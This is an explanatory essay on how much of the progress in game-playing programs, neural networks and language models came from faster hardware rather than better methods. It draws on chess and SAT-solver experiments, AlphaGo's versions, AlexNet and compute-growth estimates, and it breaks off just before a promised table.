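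One reason for the low figure is that extra speed helps less when a program is already fast. In a test of another program, Houdini 3, doubling the search from about 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added roughly 300 points, while doubling it from 2 million to 4 million added 79. The rule that every doubling adds the same number of points holds only over a limited range, so hardware's share of the improvement will tend to be smaller in studies of later years or longer periods.

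### The order of the improvements matters

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested all four combinations of old and new software and hardware on a different kind of problem. A SAT solver takes a long logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and must either find values that make the formula true or prove that none exist. Engineers use these solvers for tasks such as checking computer chip designs.

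Fichte and colleagues tested three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on the same 200 puzzles, using a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per puzzle. The last column of the table gives the result of the best solver for each combination of solver period and computer.

Hippke's experiments allow a rough version of the same comparison in chess. The old program is Rebel 6 and the new one is Stockfish 13, except that the figure for the new program on the old machine comes from Stockfish 8 running on the 486.

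| Combination | Chess rating | SAT puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Old program, old machine | 2,415 | 73 |
| Old program, new machine | 2,689 | 93 |
| New program, old machine | about 2,850 | 106 |
| New program, new machine | 3,630 | 195 |

The new machine alone let the SAT solvers solve 20 more puzzles, and the new programs alone added 33. Together they added 122, far more than the sum of the two. The machine's share of that gain is 16% (20 of 122) if we count its contribution first, but 73% (89 of 122) if we count the programs' 33 first. We can't tell from the data which order is right, because machines and programs improved together.

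Hardware's share of the chess gains also depends on which change is made first. Hardware accounts for 274 of the 1,215 rating points (23%) if the machine is changed first, and 780 (64%) if the program is changed first. The chess range is less reliable because the figures combine two versions of Stockfish, slightly different old machines and ratings from different lists. Each program also ran on a single processor core, so the figures leave out the benefit of modern chips with many cores.

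One weakness of the SAT comparison is that it counts only puzzles solved within a time limit, so a solver that nearly finishes gets no credit. That could explain some of the apparent benefit of combining new programs with new machines. But the solvers also differed greatly in how well they used extra speed. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 puzzles on the 1999 computer and 76 on the new one, while MapleSat, from 2019, went from 77 to 195. A comparison of these two solvers on the old computer alone would have shown almost no gain from twenty years of better methods.

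An improvement like MapleSat's is a scale-dependent gain, one that grows with the amount of compute. Stockfish's advantage over Rebel also grew, from about 435 points on the old machine to 940 on the new one. Thompson and colleagues count much of this kind of gain as compute, whereas Hippke counts it as software in the Rebel test. This difference explains much of the gap between their estimates of 88% and 23%.

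Even the new program's score on the old machine depends partly on modern hardware. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having new versions play large numbers of games against old ones, which would have been impractical on the computers of 1994. Since 2020 Stockfish has also evaluated positions with a small neural network trained on a huge collection of positions. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that took more compute to produce than the old program's developers could have bought, or at least to measure its effect. Hippke did neither, so some of the improvement he credited to better software came from the machines that developers used to create it.

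## Was AlphaGo a leap or the next point on a curve?

In 2006, the year a PC program beat the world chess champion, the best Go programs had just reached the level of an advanced amateur, and only on a small board. Ten years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Whether this was a leap depends on what happened in between and on how much hardware DeepMind used.

### Why Go was harder than chess

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and score by surrounding territory and each other's stones. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, puts the typical number of legal moves per turn at about 250, against 35 in chess, and the typical length of a game at about 150 moves, against 80. Multiplying out the choices gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in Go and 10¹²³ in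 chess.

Chess programs avoid searching every possible line of play by evaluating positions part-way through the game, but evaluating positions is much harder in Go. Counting pieces gives a chess program a rough idea of who is ahead, but all Go stones are alike, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight fifty moves later. The search methods that worked in chess were therefore of little use in Go.

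Shortly after Deep Blue's win in 1997, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be "a hundred years" before a computer beat humans at Go (quoted by Thompson and colleagues). It took less than 19 years. Hut was guessing, but people who built Go programs also doubted that Deep Blue's approach would work for Go. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest programs, considered brute-force search worthless in Go and thought a program would have to play more like a person.

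### Playing random games to judge a position

The first big improvement came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which avoids the need for a hand-written evaluation. Nobody needs expertise to say who has won a finished game of Go, so the program finishes the game many times over and counts the wins. It repeats four steps:

1. From the current position, the program follows the moves that look best so far. It prefers moves with a high win rate, but gives a bonus to moves it has seldom tried.
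2. When it reaches a position that it hasn't stored yet, it adds the position to its tree.
3. It plays on from there to the end of the game, choosing quick and largely random moves for both sides.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move along the path, which changes the win rates for the next round.

After thousands of rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Random games are a poor guide at first. A bad move may win 60 of its first 100 games because the simulated opponent rarely plays the one strong reply. But as the program returns to the move, it records good results for the opponent after that reply, so it tries the reply more often and the bad move's win rate falls.

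The press did notice Go programs improving before AlphaGo. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown*, published a decade after Deep Blue's win, reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, written by the developers of the program Fuego, describes its August 2009 win over a Go master, Chou Chun-hsun, on a 9-by-9 board. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* notes that another program, Crazy Stone, beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, in March 2013. Ishida had given the program a head start of four stones.

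Such head starts, called handicaps, also measure strength. Each amateur rank between two players is worth about one extra stone for the weaker player. Grace found that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was jumpier than in chess. In a yearly challenge against strong young players, which ran until 2000, the handicap at which a program could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it didn't change for three years.

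Monte Carlo tree search hardly stands out in this record, although Silver and colleagues call it the last major breakthrough in computer Go before AlphaGo. Programs improved by a little under a stone a year in the 1990s and by about a stone a year from 2009 to 2013. The data could be missing a more sudden change, because few programs before the mid-2000s played enough games against people to earn a reliable rank.

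Faster computers helped too. Grace reports that doubling a Go program's compute added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels, and estimates that hardware accounted for about half of all progress. The estimate depends on how many Elo points a stone is worth. If speed doubles every two years, hardware adds 50 points a year, which is half a stone if a stone is worth 100 points. DeepMind put the difference between adjacent amateur ranks at 230 points, which would reduce hardware's share to 22%.

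### What AlphaGo's networks added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The first, the policy network, suggests moves. DeepMind trained it on 160,000 games between strong amateurs from an online Go server, after which it predicted the player's next move correctly 57% of the time. The best earlier result from another group was 44%.

DeepMind then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. Without looking ahead, the improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games before each move.

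The second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. At first DeepMind trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical. The team solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and training on one position from each. The value network was then almost as accurate as playing out many games with the improved policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

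During a game, the policy network determines how large a bonus each move starts with. The bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 40% starts with 20 times the bonus of a move with 2%. If the search never tries the second move, the bonuses become equal only after it has tried the first 19 times. This lets AlphaGo usually ignore most of the 250 legal moves. To judge the positions it reaches, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.

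Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo on a single computer, removing these parts one at a time. Its rating was 1,457 with neither network, 2,416 with the policy network alone and 2,890 with both. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

### Was the win over Fan Hui a sudden jump?

Many specialists saw AlphaGo as a leap. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called it a "large, sudden jump in strength", and Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a win like AlphaGo's to be at least a decade away.

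The ratings support Diamond. On one computer, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone, the strongest of them, and the version that played Fan Hui was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. At 230 points per rank, these gaps are about four and five ranks, or four to five years of progress at one stone a year. AlphaGo also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it a four-stone handicap, which fits a gap of that size.

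The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Brundage (2016) argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the resources DeepMind had put in explained much of the jump. Most earlier Go programs were the work of one or two people, while AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, a large collection of games and far more hardware.

Other programs were also improving quickly with neural networks. Facebook's had gained two or three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of the program Zen had briefly reached 7 dan, near the top of the amateur scale. The comparison with older programs therefore made AlphaGo's lead look somewhat larger than it was.

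Brundage also disputed that experts had been as surprised as the press suggested. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone looking for an accurate forecast afterwards can often find one. Brundage concedes that progress had slowed since 2011, so an updated forecast would probably have given a later date.

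Brundage's strongest evidence came from DeepMind's tests of the same program on different hardware. Ordinary processors (CPUs) ran the search and the simulated games, while GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics, ran the neural networks.

| Computers | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| One | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| One | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| One | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
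| Several | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Several | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| Several | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Several | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating by almost 1,000 points, from amateur to professional strength. More than half of that gain came from adding a second GPU. A single GPU had to run both networks, which probably held up the rest of the machine. Going from 8 GPUs to 280, with 40 times as many CPUs, added only 278 points.

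By these figures, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 1,211 points stronger than Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 CPUs. AlphaGo with one GPU was about 250 points stronger than Crazy Stone, so more hardware accounted for roughly 960 points of the gap, or about 79%.

As in chess, hardware's share changes if we count it first. Giving Crazy Stone 1,202 CPUs would have doubled its compute about five times. At 100 points per doubling, that is roughly 520 points, or 43% of the gap. This is probably too high, because each doubling adds less than the one before, and Crazy Stone couldn't have used the GPUs. By this estimate, AlphaGo's methods were worth between one and three years of progress at the old rate, and its hardware accounted for most of the rest.

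### The chips that Google kept secret

Brundage had to work from the hardware in DeepMind's paper, which described the October 2015 version of AlphaGo. The version that played Lee Sedol in March 2016 ran on different chips, and Google didn't say so until two months after the match.

On 18 May 2016 Google announced the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip it had designed for neural networks. CIO's *Google's Tensor Processing Unit said to advance Moore's Law seven years* describes it as a closely guarded secret until then. In the announcement, *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, Jouppi (2016) wrote that Google had used TPUs in its data centres for more than a year, and that they had let AlphaGo "think" faster and look further ahead against Lee.

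Jouppi said the chips performed about ten times as much machine-learning work per watt, which he equated with seven years of normal hardware progress. That figure measures energy efficiency, so each chip was not necessarily ten times as fast. Still, anyone who tried in March to work out how much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware lacked this important information.

The secrecy also helps explain why published figures disagree. DeepMind's later paper on AlphaGo Zero lists 176 GPUs for the match against Fan Hui and 48 TPUs, "rather than GPUs", for the one against Lee. Brundage writes that DeepMind ultimately used the 280-GPU system, the largest it tested. Thompson and colleagues conclude that AlphaGo had roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power when it beat Lee, but their total of 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs and 48 TPUs combines hardware from different versions of the program.

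The new chips can't account for most of the 595 points that AlphaGo's rating gained in the five months between the two matches. Judging by the gain from 8 GPUs to 280, a rise of that size would have taken about 2,000 times as much hardware, far more than 48 chips could plausibly have supplied. DeepMind had also made the networks larger, trained them for longer and given the value network better games to learn from. A larger network judges positions better but takes longer over each one, so the new chips may have helped indirectly by making larger networks practical.

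### Why compute explains less in Go than in chess

Thompson and colleagues found that, among 104 Go programs since 1990, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with 246 more Elo points, almost the same as in chess. But differences in compute accounted for only 49% of the variation in ratings, compared with 88% in chess.

Thompson and colleagues don't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that new methods mattered more in Go. Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks let some programs play far better than others with similar machines. The Go ratings are also less precise, because the researchers had to infer many of them from the opponent's rank and the handicap. Random errors in the ratings lower the share that compute can explain.

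They also measured compute differently in the two games. For chess they used positions per second, which depends partly on programming skill, but for Go they used the machine's arithmetic speed, which does not. Some gains from better programming therefore count as compute in chess but not in Go.

The contrast between 88% and 49% is fragile. Thompson and colleagues also tested whether changes in compute correlated with changes in rating, which guards against mistaking two rising trends for cause and effect. Changes in compute explained 24% of the variation in rating changes in Go and 3% in chess.

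### AlphaGo Zero used fewer chips and played better

If AlphaGo's strength had come mainly from hardware, taking most of the hardware away should have made it much weaker. DeepMind's next versions come close to testing this. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports their ratings.

| Version | Best-known result | Chips for the networks during play | Elo rating |
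|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The biggest improvement in the table came after the match people remember. AlphaGo Master was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth of the chips. At 246 points per tenfold change in compute, the smaller machine should have lowered its rating by about 265 points, so better networks and training added nearly 1,400.

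DeepMind trained different networks on the same games, gave each the same search time, and traced part of this improvement to two design changes. A newer type of network borrowed from image recognition added over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more. AlphaGo Zero also learned without human games, starting with random moves and playing only against itself. An early version beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training.

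However, the table covers only the hardware used during play, and DeepMind had moved much of the computing from the match to the training. In those three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts around 200 moves, playing them one after another would take more than 12 years. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed about 1,500 machines, each playing one game at a time. The final version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games.

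Training made the network itself much stronger. AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055 when it simply played the move it rated highest, without any search. That was nearly as high as AlphaGo Fan's score with 176 GPUs, while the original policy network had scored 1,517 on its own. No program from 2006 could have reached 3,055 just by running on 1,500 machines, but DeepMind's method would also have been of little use without a lot of hardware for training.

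The win over Fan Hui was therefore a real jump, though smaller than it seemed, and the faster progress that followed was more important. Go programs had been gaining about 230 rating points a year by DeepMind's conversion, and AlphaGo then gained about 1,700 in the 15 months between the Fan Hui match and Master's online games. Ratings based largely on games between related programs tend to exaggerate such gains, but even if the true gain was half as large, progress was about three times as fast as before.

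## Why did neural networks succeed only decades after their invention?

AlphaGo's neural networks learned through backpropagation, a training method already thirty years old when the program beat Lee Sedol. One explanation for the delay is that most AI researchers had very slow computers. Hans Moravec argued in the late 1990s that computing power had determined how fast the whole field progressed.

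### Thirty years at a million instructions a second

Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, according to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), but the computing power available to a typical AI program barely rose from about 1 million instructions per second. Money was short and the number of research groups grew, so the groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) puts the price of an AI researcher's computer at $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s.

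By 1990 even a cheap personal computer ran at 1 million instructions a second, so there was no reason to buy anything slower. From then on, the power available to each AI program doubled yearly, to 30 million instructions a second in 1994 and 500 million in 1998. Moravec credits this growth for the programs of the 1990s that read print, recognised speech and drove cars across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open for sixty years, after running for five weeks at 50 million instructions a second. At 1 million, the same run would have taken almost five years.

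Chess was the main exception to the freeze. A winning chess computer brought its sponsor publicity worth millions of dollars, so companies such as IBM, AT&T and Cray lent their best machines or built special ones.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this history supported Moravec's conclusion. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he noted that Moravec's examples of progress came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need faster computers. Those researchers had instead chosen problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge, which a faster machine doesn't supply.

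Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers, since that would raise the computing power available to each program. Moravec replied that ten researchers couldn't do enough trial and error, however fast their machines. That is a sensible answer, but with it Moravec conceded that AI needed more than speed.

### Moravec's forecast for the 2020s

Moravec also estimated how much computing power would match a human brain. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job resembles something that robots already did. It detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

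1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

Scaling from the retina to the brain is the weakest step. By Moravec's figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 1 trillion. Moravec preferred to scale by volume because neurons differ greatly in size. In the same commentary, Anders Sandberg counted the signals between groups of neurons and arrived at 10,000 trillion. These estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, but that shifts the forecast by only about 13 years if computing power doubles every year.

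Moravec predicted that home computers costing about $1,000 would reach 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030. He was close on speed. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card for gamers, the RTX 5090, that can perform about 105 trillion floating-point operations a second. Its list price was $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. However, the card reaches that speed only on highly repetitive arithmetic, and ordinary processors are far slower. Moravec also thought that a computer matching the brain would need 100 trillion bytes of memory, about 3,000 times the card's 32 billion.

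Moravec's forecasts of spending were worse. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he suggested that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade". *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains that the early estimates assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never happened. By 1998 he was underestimating spending instead, and thought it unlikely that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate a human mind. AI companies have since spent far more than that, and the systems that solved famous mathematics problems in 2026 ran in data centres instead of homes.

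### Why backpropagation disappointed at first

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. To train the network, a computer has to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error in the final output.

One way to measure how each weight affects a neural network's error is to change one weight at a time and run the network again, but a network with 60,000 weights would need 60,000 extra runs for each round of adjustments. Backpropagation gets the same information in one pass, working backwards from the output and using each layer's results to calculate those for the layer before. Several people discovered the method independently before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986.

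Yann LeCun, whose networks later read bank cheques, thinks slow hardware had delayed even this step. He explains in *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) that earlier networks used units that were either on or off because multiplication was too slow. Backpropagation doesn't work with such units, because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change their output. Units with graded outputs became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions a second.

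Neural networks then fell out of favour in the mid-1990s, just when, by Moravec's account, computing power for AI was doubling every year. This counts against a simple version of his argument. LeCun says workstations were still too slow, at about 10 million floating-point operations a second, so a simple network for reading handwriting could take weeks to train. But he also blames a lack of large labelled datasets, the effort of writing the software, and the reluctance of many institutions to share code. A rival method called the support vector machine gave reliable results and required less expertise, according to *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from Hinton's 2012 course.

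In networks with many layers, the S-shaped functions then in use also tended to shrink the error signal at every layer as it passed back toward the input. If each layer passes on a quarter of the signal, only one part in 65,536 is left after eight layers, and the layers nearest the input hardly learn anything.

### Why graphics chips suit this arithmetic

In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, each example requires a million multiplications. None of them depends on the result of another, so a chip with enough arithmetic units could do them all at once. An ordinary processor does only a few things at a time. Much of its area holds circuits that select the next instruction and keep recent data nearby, which helps with programs whose next step often depends on earlier results.

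Graphics chips (GPUs) do the same calculation for many points on a screen, so their designers devoted much of the chip to hundreds of simple arithmetic units. GPUs can also fetch data from their own memory several times faster than an ordinary processor can. Fetching data still takes time, so programmers process many examples together. In a batch of 192 examples, the chip can use each weight it fetches 192 times.

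Until 2007, anyone who wanted to use a GPU for anything other than graphics had to express the task as a series of drawing operations. Nvidia then released CUDA, which let people program its chips in a language similar to C.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured how much a graphics processor sped up training. They trained networks that learn patterns from unlabelled images, using a gaming card with 240 cores. The card was 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core processor, with the greatest advantage for the largest networks. For a network with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the dual-core processor needed more than a day. Other recent networks of this type at the time had only 2 to 4 million weights. The results cover only speed, so they show that larger networks had become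 practical but not that they were any better.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) in Switzerland tested accuracy on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Other researchers had been winning on MNIST with increasingly complicated methods. Cireşan's group took the plainest kind of network, made it much bigger, and trained it with plain backpropagation on the same model of graphics card as Raina's. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of 10,000 digits, compared with 39 for the previous record.

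A difference of four digits could easily be luck, but the old method had at least matched the complicated ones. The graphics card trained the network in almost five days, about 40 times as fast as a processor, which would have needed about half a year. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, though, because the network needed both the fast graphics card and extra training examples. They made these by rotating, stretching and distorting the 60,000 training images before every pass, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. Without them, it would probably have memorised the training set. Other researchers had already used distorted images to set a record in 2003.

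### AlexNet

The field turned to neural networks after a contest in October 2012. Entrants had to sort photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection, into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the winning entry, later known as AlexNet, which had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

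AlexNet was a convolutional network, in which the same small pattern detector scans every part of the image. LeCun had developed this type of network in the late 1980s. AlexNet had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as a network LeCun described in 1998. Krizhevsky trained it in five to six days on two gaming cards that cost about $500 each. The computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hansen Hsu, 2025).

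The team reached the winning error rate of 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven separately trained networks, two of which had also learned from a larger set of photographs. A single network had an error rate of about 18%, which would still have won comfortably.

AlexNet was a milestone for specialists, and like many others it looked more sudden than it was. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) dates deep networks' first contest wins to three handwriting competitions in 2009. In 2011 a convolutional network that Cireşan's group had trained on GPUs won four image-recognition contests. Hsu says these wins did not change the field because the datasets were small. LeCun recalls that computer-vision researchers largely ignored other record results from convolutional networks in those years. Within two years of AlexNet, almost everyone in computer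 vision had adopted convolutional networks, partly because the AlexNet team had published its code.

### Was hardware the bottleneck?

A rough calculation shows that AlexNet was out of reach for LeCun in the mid-1990s. Training went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, at roughly 4 billion operations per image. On a workstation that performed 10 million operations a second, this would have taken almost 1,500 years.

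By Moravec's figures, the best supercomputers of 1998 were already about as fast as the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012, but they cost tens of millions of dollars and their owners needed them for physics. The bottleneck was therefore the price of computing, as Moravec had argued. Graphics cards removed it, and sales to gamers had paid for their development.

Hinton came to a similar view, although his numbers varied. In the 2012 lecture, he said that the computers of the 1980s were thousands of times too slow and the labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. His later slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, change these figures to millions for computers and thousands for datasets. The later figure for computers is more accurate by the standard of AlexNet, since the two graphics cards used to train it were a few million times as fast as a workstation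 of the late 1980s.

Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* argues that LeCun couldn't have trained something like AlexNet in the early 1990s, even with a supercomputer, because he wouldn't have had enough pictures. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building the ImageNet image dataset in 2007, when few of her colleagues thought so many pictures would be useful. According to the article, her team first calculated that students would need more than 18 years to label the images, but workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did it in two.

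The ImageNet dataset wasn't enough by itself. Entrants to the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 had about as many labelled images as AlexNet's creators, but the winners in those years used support vector machines and improved only slightly on earlier work. AlexNet still needed the large dataset, because a network with 60 million weights can memorise a small one instead of learning from it. Krizhevsky and colleagues had trouble with this even with 1.2 million images.

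Many researchers had credited the revival of neural networks to pre-training, which Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov promoted in 2006. This method trains a deep network one layer at a time on unlabelled data and uses backpropagation only at the end. Pre-training did bring people back to the subject, but Cireşan's network set its record without it. Hinton concedes in his slides that deep networks can be trained without it, though it helps when labelled data is scarce.

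Smaller changes in method proved more durable. AlexNet's units used a simple function, max(0, x), which outputs zero for a negative sum and otherwise leaves the sum unchanged. Unlike the earlier S-shaped functions, it doesn't shrink the error signal of an active unit. In a test, a small network needed only a sixth as many training steps with this function as with an S-shaped one. If the same was true of AlexNet, the function's compute-equivalent gain (the factor by which computing power would have had to grow to give the same improvement) was six. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks without the simpler function.

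They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that the network can't rely on memorised combinations. Dropout roughly doubled the number of steps needed, so it suited people with computing power to spare.

A 2022 experiment separates the contributions of hardware, methods and data more cleanly, though on a much smaller problem. An AI researcher rebuilt a network with about 10,000 weights that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read digits. Training took three days on the original workstation and 90 seconds on a laptop. The researcher then tried newer methods, including dropout and shifted copies of the images, as well as a larger training set. The table shows how many of 2,007 test digits the network misread.

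| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

With the original amount of data, modern methods removed about 60% of the errors. Training took nearly four times as long, which would have meant about 12 days in 1989. LeCun's team could therefore have built a much better digit reader on the computer they already owned if they had known how to train it, so slow hardware can't directly explain why they didn't.

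Faster hardware may indirectly explain the gains from new methods, since people usually find such methods by trying things out. At three days per attempt, a researcher can test about 120 ideas a year. At 90 seconds per attempt, testing that many takes three hours. The gains from new methods also ran out quickly in the experiment, and going further would have required a bigger network and therefore a faster computer.

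AlexNet's success had several causes, and we can't tell from its timing which mattered most, because they all arrived within about five years: CUDA in 2007, ImageNet in 2009, and the simpler activation function and dropout between 2010 and 2012. But hardware was probably the main constraint. The network's basic design was over twenty years old, and the missing methods were fairly simple. Even with those methods, a 1990s workstation would have needed 1,500 years to do the arithmetic that AlexNet's hardware did in a week.

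### The hardware lottery

If a lack of suitable chips held back neural networks, it may still be holding back other good ideas. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe an idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge as logical rules, was the winner until the mid-1980s. LISP and Prolog, the programming languages AI researchers favoured, suited such rules well but made neural networks awkward to build.

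In one of Hooker's examples, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. The idea hadn't changed much, but the second team's chips suited it far better.

In earlier decades, hardware suited to neural networks wasn't enough to make them succeed. In the early 1990s, LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs built a chip called ANNA that ran convolutional networks about 500 times as fast as the best workstations. ANNA came close to commercial use, but AT&T's engineers instead ran the networks in software on more ordinary chips. Within two years, general-purpose reprogrammable chips could match ANNA's speed, because a specialized chip with few buyers couldn't keep up with chips that had a mass market.

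The Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the 1980s, is a less clear case. Hooker says its makers designed it for logic programming and that it suited neural networks poorly. But one of its creators told Web of Stories that people did try neural networks on it and that it was "thousands of times too slow". If so, the lack of computing power was a bigger problem than the type of hardware.

Hooker expects the hardware lottery to become harsher, because companies now design chips around the models they already sell. By her figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so few companies will build one for an unproven idea. Her main example of an idea that could lose out is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to better recognize objects seen from different angles. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but very slowly on GPUs and Google's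 TPUs.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, which write a text one token after another. Text diffusion models start with noise and refine a whole passage at once, and the paper suggests that they may be less successful because they lack efficient hardware. This example is doubtful because Google demonstrated a very fast text diffusion model in May 2025, so existing chips can evidently run them well.

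As Hooker acknowledges, we can't see how a failed method would have done on better hardware. Supporters of any such method could blame the chips. In 2020 Hooker also thought it risky to assume that deep neural networks were the only way forward. They have since advanced much further than most people expected, but we still don't know whether another method would have done better with the same investment.

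Poor performance on today's chips is weak evidence against a method, but it isn't evidence for it. A better test is whether the method does well on problems small enough that hardware hardly matters. Neural networks passed that test long before 2012. They were reading millions of cheques a day in the 1990s, while most researchers were losing interest in them.

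## How much of the progress of language models comes from computing power?

AlexNet trained for less than a week on two gaming graphics cards, while the largest language models now train for months in data centres full of specialised chips. The extra compute could have come from better chips or bigger budgets. The models also improved because researchers found better ways to train them.

### Better chips supplied about a quarter of the extra compute

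OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training AlphaGo Zero had taken 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet five years earlier. Between 1959 and 2012, the compute used to train well-known systems doubled about every two years, roughly as fast as chips improved. After 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, or about tenfold a year.

The computing power used in large AI projects grew faster than chips improved. OpenAI attributed this mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Large projects used one to eight graphics chips in 2012–2014 and 10 to 100 in 2014–2016.

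*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) compared this growth with the price of computing. The price of a unit of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on the period, while the cost of the largest experiments rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware therefore accounts for only 8 to 24% of the growth. Carey concluded that the trend would become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years.

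Growth in training compute slowed, but using AlphaGo Zero as an endpoint had made the earlier growth look faster than it was. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master from its trend because most of their training compute went into simulating games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, while the cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year. A dollar therefore bought about 1.4 times as much compute each year (5 divided by 3.5), close to the 1.49-fold improvement that Epoch AI measured in chips since 2023. By these figures, hardware gains account for 22% of the growth in compute and higher spending for 78%.

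Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 by chip speed, number of chips and length of training. The last column converts the yearly rates into shares, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

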